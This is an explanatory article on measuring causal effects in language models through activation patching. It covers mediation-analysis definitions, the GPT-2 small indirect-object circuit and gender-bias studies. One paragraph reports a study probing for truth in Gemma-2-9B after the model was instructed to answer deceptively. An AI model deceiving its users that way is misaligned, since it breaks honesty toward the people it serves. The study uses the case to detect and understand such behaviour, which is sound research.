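# Measuring the causal effect of interventions on neural network components

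## Interventions on a running language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its standard tools is the intervention, in which a researcher runs a trained network, replaces the numbers that one part has computed, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers use this change to calculate an effect size, which estimates how much the part contributes to a behaviour. They use effect sizes to rank the parts of a model and identify the few that carry out a particular task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) list several names for the technique, including activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention, and observe that papers tend to differ in how they choose prompts and measure the effect.

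### How a transformer computes its output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 124 million parameters.

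Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At every position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and its output is a weighted average of information from those positions. Researchers say that the head "attends" to a position when the weight on it is large. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP layer applies the same nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately, so it doesn't move information between positions.

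Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vectors they receive. Each one adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take that sum as their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this sum out in full. After two layers it is

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and Attn₁ is the combined output of all the heads in the first layer. (The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part receives it.)

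This additive structure makes interventions easy to carry out, because replacing one head's output changes exactly one term of the sum. The result is harder to interpret, because every later head and MLP layer receives the altered sum and computes something different, while the other terms still carry information from the original prompt past the replaced head. The bypass of a part of the model is the set of routes from input to output that go around it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream gives every head and MLP layer a bypass.

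After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the tokens' probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

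The activation of part of a network consists of the values that part computes on a given prompt. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace, such as an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the residual stream.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An older way to study activations is to train a probe. A researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input with some property, such as whether a sentence is true, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier succeeds, the activation contains information about the property. Barez and colleagues explain that a successful probe does not show that the model uses this information. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may have learned to detect another property that correlates with the labelled one.

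*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that, in a transformer that counts shapes in images, the activations that reveal the count to a probe are not always the ones that affect the model's answer. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained a shape, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but replacing the activation of a single shape that appeared in both images was enough to change the answer from one to two. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

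The gap is less stark in language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into many separate directions and removed sets of them. Removing directions that mattered both to the probe and, by a gradient-based estimate, to the model's answer flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When the researchers selected directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12% flipped for directions that mattered to both and 8.5% for those that mattered only to the probe.

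An intervention tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations, because the researcher controls the whole computation. The researcher replaces one activation and keeps the weights and the prompt the same, so any change in the output is an effect of the replacement. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the language of causal inference to the whole field. In that language, the researcher sets a variable to a value that it would not naturally have taken. If the output does not change, the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. If it does change, the experiment shows that the activation matters on these inputs, but the researcher still has to work out what information it carried.

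### Patching step by step

The usual experiment compares a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, with a corrupted prompt, changed to remove or reverse that behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small completes the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose natural completion is "John". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up one to one.

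The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, record the output, and save the activations of all the components of interest. Programmers call this caching.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one, and let all later layers compute from the altered residual stream.
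4. Compare the output of this patched run with the output from step 2, and repeat step 3 for the next component.

If the patched run gives "Mary" a much higher score than the corrupted run did, the component carries information that helps the model find the right name. Testing every head in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to heads or neurons once the search has narrowed.

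The experiment can also be run in reverse, by inserting a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt. Researchers call this noising, and they call the version in the numbered steps denoising. The two can give very different results for the same component.

A compact notation covers all of these runs. Let a stand for the clean prompt, a' for the corrupted prompt, and M for the component under study, so that M(a) is its activation on the clean prompt. Let Y be the output measure, a single number computed from the model's output. In the example, Y could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Two prompts and two possible activations then give four outputs:

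| | Component has its clean activation | Component has its corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a') |

Y(a) and Y(a') come from ordinary runs, and the other two come from patched runs. Most effect sizes in this literature use differences between these four numbers. With the example prompts, Y(a) is positive, Y(a') is negative, and the value from a patched run is typically between them. Patching a component with the activation it already had must leave the output exactly the same, which provides a simple test of the code.

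### The indirect object task

The example sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer is the person who receives the object. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and items. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

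A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something close to this, and sorted them into seven groups. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Function in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
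| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that "and" and produce the same repeat signal by a second route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repeat signal to the final word, "to", where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
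| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Supply the answer when the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a variant in which the replaced activation reaches only a chosen destination. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and there is no right answer.

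They then tested what each group does. To check whether name movers copy names, they simulated a head attending fully to a single name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the routes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers shifted their attention back towards the first "John".

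Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by ablation, which means replacing an activation with one that should carry no information about the particular input. Here they used an average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads had unexpectedly started to supply the answer.

Some of these labels are better supported than others. Wang and colleagues say they skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they did not study the MLP layers in detail. The backup group consists of the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the name movers were removed, but only four of them closely resemble name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one of the other four, head 11.2, lowers the logit difference in the intact model.

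GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but it remains the usual test case for new ways of measuring effects, mainly because people worked out the roles of its heads by hand, partly by disabling whole groups of heads. Researchers can therefore check a new method's results against those roles, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports experiments on four models roughly a hundred times larger, and then on GPT-2 small because the roles of its heads were settled before the study began. GPT-2 small is also convenient because matched prompts for this task are freely available, whereas Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, describe writing such pairs for new data as the practical bottleneck.

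It is uncertain how far results from this one model apply to other models. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the smallest set of heads that met a threshold of 0.9 on the task contained three heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but only two in each of five models of the same size that a Stanford group had trained from different random seeds.

### Four choices in every effect size

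An effect size depends on four choices, whether or not the report states them. The first is the pair of prompts, because patching detects only the effects of what differs between them. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" still leaves a repeated name in the sentence, while using three unrelated names removes the repetition, so the two changes test different heads.

The researcher also chooses the replacement activation. It can be the activation from the corrupted prompt, zero, an average over many prompts, or the original activation with random noise added. Mueller and colleagues regard these as distinct operations that reveal different kinds of components.

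Researchers also have to choose how to measure the output. The logit difference depends only on the model's scores for two names, while the probability of the correct name also depends on its scores for the rest of the vocabulary. Some researchers instead measure how far the intervention shifts the entire distribution over next words.

The last choice is which component or group of components to change. A researcher can replace a head's activation at one position or at all of them, and can patch heads one at a time or several at once. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only because they disabled the three name movers together.

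## Total, direct and indirect effects

The differences between these four outputs take their names from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A medical treatment may act partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and partly by other routes. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate these two parts of an exposure's effect on a disease. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, extended the idea to effects that travel along any chosen set of causal paths, in both linear and nonlinear systems. When researchers apply this framework to a network, the change of prompt is the treatment, the component is the mediator, and the output measure is the outcome.

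### A drug that makes patients take aspirin

Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health service that wants to know whether the drug helps people under their existing habits needs the total effect. This is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it, when all patients take as much aspirin as they like.

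A doctor who wants to know whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to compare treated and untreated patients who all take the same set dose of aspirin. Pearl calls the difference in their outcomes a controlled direct effect. Each aspirin dose has its own controlled direct effect, and these effects differ if aspirin changes how well the drug works.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer plans to remove the side effect and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts, so the right comparison is to give each patient the drug while keeping their aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug, rather than at a single dose for everyone. The resulting change in recovery is the pure direct effect.

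For the pure indirect effect, each patient instead goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so any change in recovery is due to the extra aspirin. Pearl points out that indirect effects have no controlled version. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks the route through aspirin, but the direct route has no variable to fix.

Robins and Greenland also defined a total indirect effect (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*). For this effect, everyone receives the drug, and we compare their outcomes when they take the aspirin the drug leads them to take with their outcomes when they take only what they would have taken without the drug. Both indirect effects measure what the extra aspirin does, the pure one in untreated patients and the total one in treated patients.

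The pure and controlled direct effects can be very different. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's pure direct effect on this patient is zero, because keeping them off aspirin stops the drug from working, but its controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is positive. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the pure indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers with the drug and does not recover without it. The total indirect effect equals the drug's total effect.

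### A worked example

In a network, the "direct" effect is whatever travels through the bypass, even by way of other heads and MLP layers. Suppose that a researcher patches one head, measures the logit difference, and obtains these four values:

- Y(a) = 3 on the clean prompt
- Y(a') = −1 on the corrupted prompt
- Y(a', M(a)) = 1 on the corrupted prompt with the head's clean activation (denoising)
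- Y(a, M(a')) = 2 on the clean prompt with the head's corrupted activation (noising)

Subtraction gives the effects. In the table, Y(a, m) is the output on the clean prompt when the researcher sets the head's activation to m.

| Effect | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | 3 − (−1) = 4 |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | 3 if m is M(a'), 2 if m is M(a) |
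| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 3 − 2 = 1 |

For a single pair of prompts, the pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect with m set to the corrupted activation. The two can differ when the researcher averages over many pairs, because the controlled direct effect uses one value of m for every pair, such as zero, while the pure direct effect uses each pair's own corrupted activation.

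Denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect. Comparing the noising run with the corrupted run instead of the clean one gives the pure direct effect.

The pure direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect: 3 + 1 = 4. This holds whatever the network computes, because the output of the noising run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

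[Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] = Y(a) − Y(a')

The sum describes a change from the corrupted run to the clean run in two steps. Changing everything except the head moves the output from −1 to 2, and then changing the head moves it from 2 to 3. In the opposite order, changing the head moves the output from −1 to 1, and changing everything else moves it from 1 to 3.

The pure direct and pure indirect effects sum to 3 + 2 = 5, which is more than the total effect. Both start from the corrupted run, so each is the first step of a different sequence. They don't sum to the total effect because the head's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the model.

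This affects any claim about the share of a behaviour that passes through a component. Richardson and Rotnitzky discuss an imagined trial of a stop-smoking programme, in which the pure direct effect divided by the total effect is the fraction of the benefit to the heart that does not involve blood pressure. In the example of the head and the bypass, the same calculation attributes three quarters of the total effect to the bypass, which leaves one quarter for the head. A researcher who divides the pure indirect effect by the total effect would report that the head accounts for half.

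In a linear system there would be no such disagreement. Suppose that the output is

Y = B + wM

where B is the contribution of the bypass, which depends only on the prompt, M is the head's activation and w is a fixed weight. Replacing M(a') with M(a) then adds w(M(a) − M(a')) to the output on either prompt, so the two indirect effects are equal. The pure direct effect and every controlled direct effect are equal too, because each is the change in B. With a total effect of 4 and a direct effect of 3, both indirect effects would have to be 1, and the denoising run would have given 0 instead of 1.

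Pearl proved that, even in nonlinear systems, the total effect of going from a' to a equals the pure indirect effect of that change minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change, from a to a'. In the example, the reverse direct effect is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a) = 1 − 3 = −2, so the total effect is 2 − (−2) = 4. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that the older literature on direct effects used linear models, in which the controlled and pure direct effects are the same, so the distinction did not arise.

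### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Papers on language models often report a "natural indirect effect" (NIE), but the term does not always refer to the same quantity. Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the pure direct effect and renamed it the "natural" direct effect. His natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), which is 2 in the example.

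*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) follows Pearl and applies these definitions to the neurons and attention heads of language models. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal methods in the field.

*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models recognise that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" need not imply that Mia pushed one alone. Ban and colleagues observed that Vig and colleagues had used the pure indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects were guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models. They instead used "NIE" for the total indirect effect, which makes the sum hold in nonlinear models too. It also holds for the log odds ratios they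 used to measure effects, because the middle term still cancels.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also use "NIE" for the total indirect effect, which is 1 in the example. They explain in a footnote that they follow a convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, and that it suits current practice because researchers who study transformers now use noising more often than denoising. VanderWeele has not always kept to that convention. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) defines the natural indirect effect as Pearl does and instead changes the direct effect to Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)). This is 2 in the example, so the parts again sum to 4.

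| Quantity | Value in the example | Works that call it "natural" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 3 | Pearl; Vig and colleagues; Ban and colleagues |
| Total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 2 | Ogburn and VanderWeele |
| Pure indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 2 | Pearl; Vig and colleagues; Ogburn and VanderWeele |
| Total indirect effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 1 | Ban and colleagues; Vaidvanathan and colleagues |

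Some papers use other names for these effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a "causal indirect effect" for attention heads in tasks such as finding antonyms. The experiment inserts a head's average activation from clean runs into a run on a corrupted prompt, whose examples pair unrelated words, and records the change in the probability of the right answer. This is a pure indirect effect, with an average as the replacement activation. Mueller and colleagues define an "indirect effect" as the output of a normal run minus the output of the same run with the component changed. This is the total indirect effect if the normal run uses the clean prompt and the new activation comes from the corrupted one. If the prompts are swapped, it is the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed.

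To compare two papers, a reader therefore has to check the formula in each, especially which prompt the model was given during the patched run.

### Why the effects are hard to identify in people

A trial can estimate the total effect of Pearl's drug by assigning the drug at random, and a controlled direct effect by also assigning the dose of aspirin. The pure and total indirect effects are much harder to estimate because they involve quantities such as Y(a, M(a')), a patient's recovery with the drug and the dose of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual because it combines an outcome under one treatment with the mediator value the same person would have had under the other.

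Pearl explains that measuring the indirect effect would mean testing the same patients twice. The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat them, and then they are no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way to estimate direct effects, can give biased results.

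Pearl's solution is to assume that the dose people would take under one treatment is statistically independent of how they would respond to the other treatment at any fixed dose, at least among people with the same measured characteristics. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the dose and the outcome, the pure direct effect is then a weighted average of controlled direct effects:

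pure direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a', m)] · P(m | a')

E(Y | a, m) is the average outcome among people with treatment a and dose m, and P(m | a') is the share of untreated people who take dose m. A researcher can estimate every term from ordinary data.

Critics object to the assumption because it breaks with the principle that causal claims should reduce to possible experiments. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomised experiment could test it, even in principle, because nobody can observe both of the quantities it relates in the same person. They describe one reply, which is to imagine splitting the treatment into two parts, one with no direct effect on the mediator and one with no direct effect on the outcome. Pearl's formula then gives the result of an experiment on the two parts, but only if a researcher can say what they are and argue that each behaves as required.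 Naimi and colleagues (2014) reviewed this dispute for epidemiologists and noted that a recent review of mediation analysis for the same readers had not mentioned it.

In some systems, Pearl's assumption cannot hold. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can identify the effect along a chosen set of paths, a problem Pearl had left open four years earlier. The obstacle is a variable called a recanting witness. Ogburn and VanderWeele define it as a variable that the treatment affects along a path the researcher wants to include, and that then affects the outcome along both an included path and an excluded one.

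Suppose the drug also disturbs sleep, and that poor sleep both makes patients take aspirin and directly slows their recovery. To isolate the effect through aspirin, a patient's aspirin intake has to reflect their sleep with the drug, while sleep's direct effect on recovery has to reflect their sleep without it. The same patient's sleep can't have both values at once. Sleep is called a "recanting witness" here, after a witness who gives one account and then takes it back.

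### Exact computation in a network

Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that every component of a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream just before the component feeds both the component and the path that bypasses it. In a study of people, this would prevent the researcher from recovering the effect from standard experiments. In a network, the researcher can produce the otherwise impossible combination with a denoising run, where the head's output reflects the stream from the clean prompt while the bypass carries the stream from the corrupted one. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can observe a trained model's outcome for the same sentence under any intervention, but can observe only one outcome for a patient in a trial.

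The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so there are no unmeasured common causes. For a given component, output measure and pair of prompts, each effect can be calculated directly, without statistical uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when researchers average over a sample of prompts and draw conclusions about prompts they did not test.

The same reasoning applies to effects along particular paths. Pearl defined these effects by giving each part of a system new values for inputs on the chosen path and reference values for all other inputs. Researchers can make these changes directly in a neural network, as Wang and colleagues did when they used path patching to trace the indirect object identification circuit.

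### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used these definitions to find out which parts of GPT-2 carry associations between gender and occupation. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their output measure was the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which was about 0.14 for this prompt. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%, for a ratio of 13.1.

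Here the original prompt takes the role of a' and the edited prompt takes the role of a. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as a proportional change:

total effect = (Y(a) − Y(a')) / Y(a') = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They also divided the direct and indirect effects by Y(a'), because the raw ratios varied greatly between sentences. This makes an effect look large when the original ratio is small.

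Vig and colleagues repeated the measurement with 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations, giving 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the associations came from training. The effect was much larger for occupations stereotyped as female (129) than for those stereotyped as male (15). They suggest that the female occupations in their list were more strongly stereotyped.

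For attention heads, they used a different set of prompts, from the Winobias test. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model might continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). The edit changed "she" to "he". They replaced only each head's attention weights and left the information at the positions it attends to unchanged. Patching a head's whole output, as in the indirect object studies, is a larger intervention.

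A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then built up a group of heads, each time adding the one that increased the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. One of them attended directly to the occupation that fits the stereotype, and another to the words after it.

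Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is what remains after positive and negative contributions partly cancel. For the main results, Vig and colleagues removed prompts with negative total effects and the lowest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small and roughly doubled the average total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. The most important heads were largely the same with and without the filter.

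Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of changing all the heads at once with the sum of the effects of changing each head separately. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. They concluded that the heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias.

For neurons, by contrast, the separate effects summed to much less than the joint effect. On the occupation prompts, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect 112.3 in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.9 and 225.2 in the largest GPT-2. The joint effect has to equal the total effect, because setting every neuron at the word "nurse" to its value for "man" produces the same output as putting "man" in the prompt. Vig and colleagues interpret the small sums as evidence that neurons amplify one another's effects. Part of the gap may come from the output measure, since contributions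 that add in the logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities.

Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly summed to the total effect, even though they had used the pure version of both and GPT-2 is far from linear. They showed that this happens when

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

which says that the total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect. To check, they calculated both sides for every head and every Winobias prompt and fitted a line through the results. The slope was 1.04, so the two effects were nearly equal on average, but the line explained only 78% of the variance, which leaves room for sizeable differences in individual cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the choice of prompts, which differed by a single pronoun and so changed the activations very little.

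## Two indirect effects and the interaction between them

The two indirect effects can differ, although Vig and colleagues found that they nearly agreed. The rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt in denoising, which gives the pure effect, and the clean prompt in noising, which gives the total effect. If later layers use a head's output differently on the two prompts, the two experiments give different values for that head.

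The interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect:

interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')]

= Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

In the earlier worked example, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 2 + (−1) = −1. The head's clean activation adds 2 to the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, but only 1 when it runs on the clean prompt. A positive interaction would mean the head's clean activation adds more on the clean prompt.

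The formula is symmetric in the head and its bypass. Grouping the same four outputs differently gives the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect, which is 2 − 3 = −1 again. The interaction therefore measures both how far the head's effect depends on the bypass and how far the bypass's effect depends on the head, and the four outputs give no basis for attributing it to either one alone.

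### Exchanging the two prompts

Suppose a researcher swaps the labels, calling the "John" prompt clean and the "Mary" prompt corrupted. The run that used to be noising is now denoising, and its effect is now Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), which is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed. Similarly, the new total indirect effect is the old pure indirect effect with its sign reversed. The interaction stays the same, because swapping a and a' only reorders its four terms.

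A researcher who relabels the prompts will usually redefine the output measure too, as the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", so that the clean prompt still gives the higher value. This reverses every sign once more:

| Effect | Original labels | Labels exchanged | Labels exchanged and output measure reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | 2 | −1 | 1 |
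| Total indirect effect | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Interaction | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column describes the same network and the same four runs as the first, but the two indirect effects are swapped and the interaction has the opposite sign. The choice between these columns is arbitrary when the prompts are mirror images, but less so when the network shows the behaviour on only one of them, as when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names and has no right answer.

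### Three-way and four-way decompositions

In the worked example, the pure direct and pure indirect effects came to 5, although the total effect was only 4. The interaction accounts for the discrepancy. In the three-way decomposition developed by VanderWeele,

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

or 4 = 3 + 2 − 1. Adding the interaction to the pure indirect effect gives the total indirect effect, and adding it to the pure direct effect gives the total direct effect. The two older ways of splitting the total effect in two differ only in which part receives the interaction.

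VanderWeele later divided the pure direct effect as well, which gives four parts. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, write these parts in a form that suits a mediator with many possible values, such as an activation. The researcher picks a fixed reference value m*, for example zero. Suppose that, with the head's output set to zero, the logit difference is 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The parts are then:

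| Part | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | 2.5 |
| Reference interaction | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') − Y(a, m*) + Y(a', m*) | 0.5 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | −1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 2 |

The patching literature calls the mediated interaction simply the interaction. It can be nonzero only if changing the prompt changes the head's activation. The reference interaction can be nonzero without such a change because it compares the head's corrupted activation with the reference value. Gao and colleagues note that it is zero when the two are the same. A researcher who patches only with activations from a single pair of prompts, rather than with zero or an average, therefore needs only the three-way version.

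### Redundant and cooperating components

Heimersheim and Nanda use two hypothetical circuits to explain the difference between noising and denoising. In each circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C, which determines the output. All three components are on (1) for the clean prompt and off (0) for the corrupted prompt. C is on in the OR circuit if either A or B is on, and in the AND circuit only if both are.

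The effects of A follow from the four runs:

| | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a): A and B on | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a', M(a)): only A on | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a')): only B on | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a'): A and B off | 0 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect of A | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

In the OR circuit, denoising detects both A and B, while noising detects neither, because either one alone keeps the output on. In the AND circuit, noising detects both and denoising detects neither, because turning on one component has no effect while the other is off. Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin, is an AND case.

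Neither experiment correctly divides the total effect between A and B in both circuits. The total effect is 1 in each circuit, but the pure indirect effects of A and B sum to 2 in the OR circuit, and their total indirect effects sum to 2 in the AND circuit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such structures among the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They added a third type, the ADDER, in which contributions sum and the interaction is zero. They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising, then classified a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

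To check this on the indirect object task, they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one, whereas removing two ADDER connections changed it much more. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, partly because OR connections were selected from those that noising had failed to find. The classification also agreed with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned by hand. OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

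The number of connections of each type depended on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time and keeps those above a threshold, found similar numbers of all three types. Methods that learn which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues also had to make the noising and denoising circuits about the same size, because otherwise the larger circuit would contain extra ADDER connections that look like AND or OR. Their results are good evidence that all three structures exist in GPT-2 small but don't establish how common each one is.

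### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. This reading is now common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats it in its introduction to the method, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) turns it into two scores:

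sufficiency score = (Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')) / (Y(a) − Y(a'))

necessity score = (Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')) / (Y(a) − Y(a'))

The sufficiency score is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect, and the necessity score is the pure direct effect divided by the total effect. In the worked example, they are 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/4 = 0.75. A higher sufficiency score means the component is more sufficient, but a lower necessity score means it is more necessary. The two scores add up to 1 whenever the interaction is zero. Here the interaction is −1, so they add up to 1 − (−1/4) = 1.25.

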